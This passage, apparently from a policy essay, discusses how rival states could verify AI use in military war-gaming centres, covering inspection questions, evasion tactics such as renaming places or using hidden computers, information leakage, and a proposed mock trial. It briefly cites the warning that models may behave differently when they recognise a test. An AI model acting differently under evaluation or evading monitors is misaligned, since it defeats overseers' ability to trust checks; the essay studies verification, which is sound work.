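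Both sides also have to agree on a useful question. "Did this model send anything outside the war-gaming centre?" is fairly good, because inspectors can identify the cables. "Did this game use a real war plan?" is closer to what the rival wants to know but easier to evade. The rival could put a secret list of real bases and military units into the sealed room, where a program would search the game for them. But a Chinese staff could pass this search by renaming Taiwan "Green Island" and moving it a few hundred kilometres.

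Answers to questions about how a model behaves may also be misleading because, as Dong warns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong wants trust to rest on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly.

Many answers that each reveal little can together reveal a great deal. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the rival could ask new ones. Baker and colleagues allow for either fixed tests or flexible questioning by people or AI agents, and note that human questioners pose more problems for confidentiality. Daley wants designers to measure what repeated answers reveal, especially when a state combines them with other data. He cites a method that reduced leaks in six limited tasks,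 but it has not been tested against a hostile government.

The most dangerous result of a check is a false "no", which wrongly fails an honest owner. A system that runs 10,000 checks a day and makes this error once in every 10,000 will do so about once a day. To clear itself, the owner may have to open files that the check was supposed to protect. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on who investigates and how many failures count as a violation. Otherwise an honest owner might refuse to open its files in a crisis, and the rival would probably assume that the violation was real.

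### A trial that two rivals could run

The United States and China could measure much of this without admitting anyone to a real military site. Each would build a mock war-gaming centre with a publicly available model, invented countries and no secret data, and the two would take turns as owner and inspector. The Group of Scientific Experts offers a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, which could begin as parallel national exercises. Vaynman would advise developing the monitoring tools together from the start, so that both sides understood the tools' limits.

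A sealed random draw would determine what the owner does in each of 600 runs. In 300, the owner would follow the rules. In 100, it would send results from the declared machines to a mock headquarters, in another 100 it would run a copy of the model on a hidden computer, and in the last 100 an officer would carry the results out by hand. After each run, the inspector would have to say whether the owner had cheated.

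If the inspector raised no false alarms in the 300 honest runs, both sides could be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate was below about 1 per cent. If it caught 80 of the 100 violations on declared machines, the true detection rate would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent. Detection would very likely be much lower for the hidden computer and the officer on foot, and the trial would measure how much lower.

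The same trial could measure what the checks give away. Before each of 100 runs, the owner would choose a harmless secret, such as which of ten opening moves it had set its model to prefer. A second team from the inspecting side would study everything the checks had released and try to guess the secret. Random guessing would get about ten right, so 40 correct guesses would indicate that the checks were revealing information about the secret.

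The two sides could then repeat the trial with better analytical software. If both detection and correct guesses rose, that would support Daley's warning that stronger monitoring also strengthens spying. If only detection rose, yes-or-no checks would have avoided that problem, at least in the mock centre.

Neither government would use its best hacking methods in such a trial, because the other would learn about them. A trial that found no serious leak would therefore show only that the design had withstood the attacks each side was willing to reveal, though a serious leak would still be strong evidence against it. The trial also could not measure how much a leak from a real war-gaming centre would help an enemy in a war. Each government would have to estimate that for itself, and a cautious one might still keep its centre closed.
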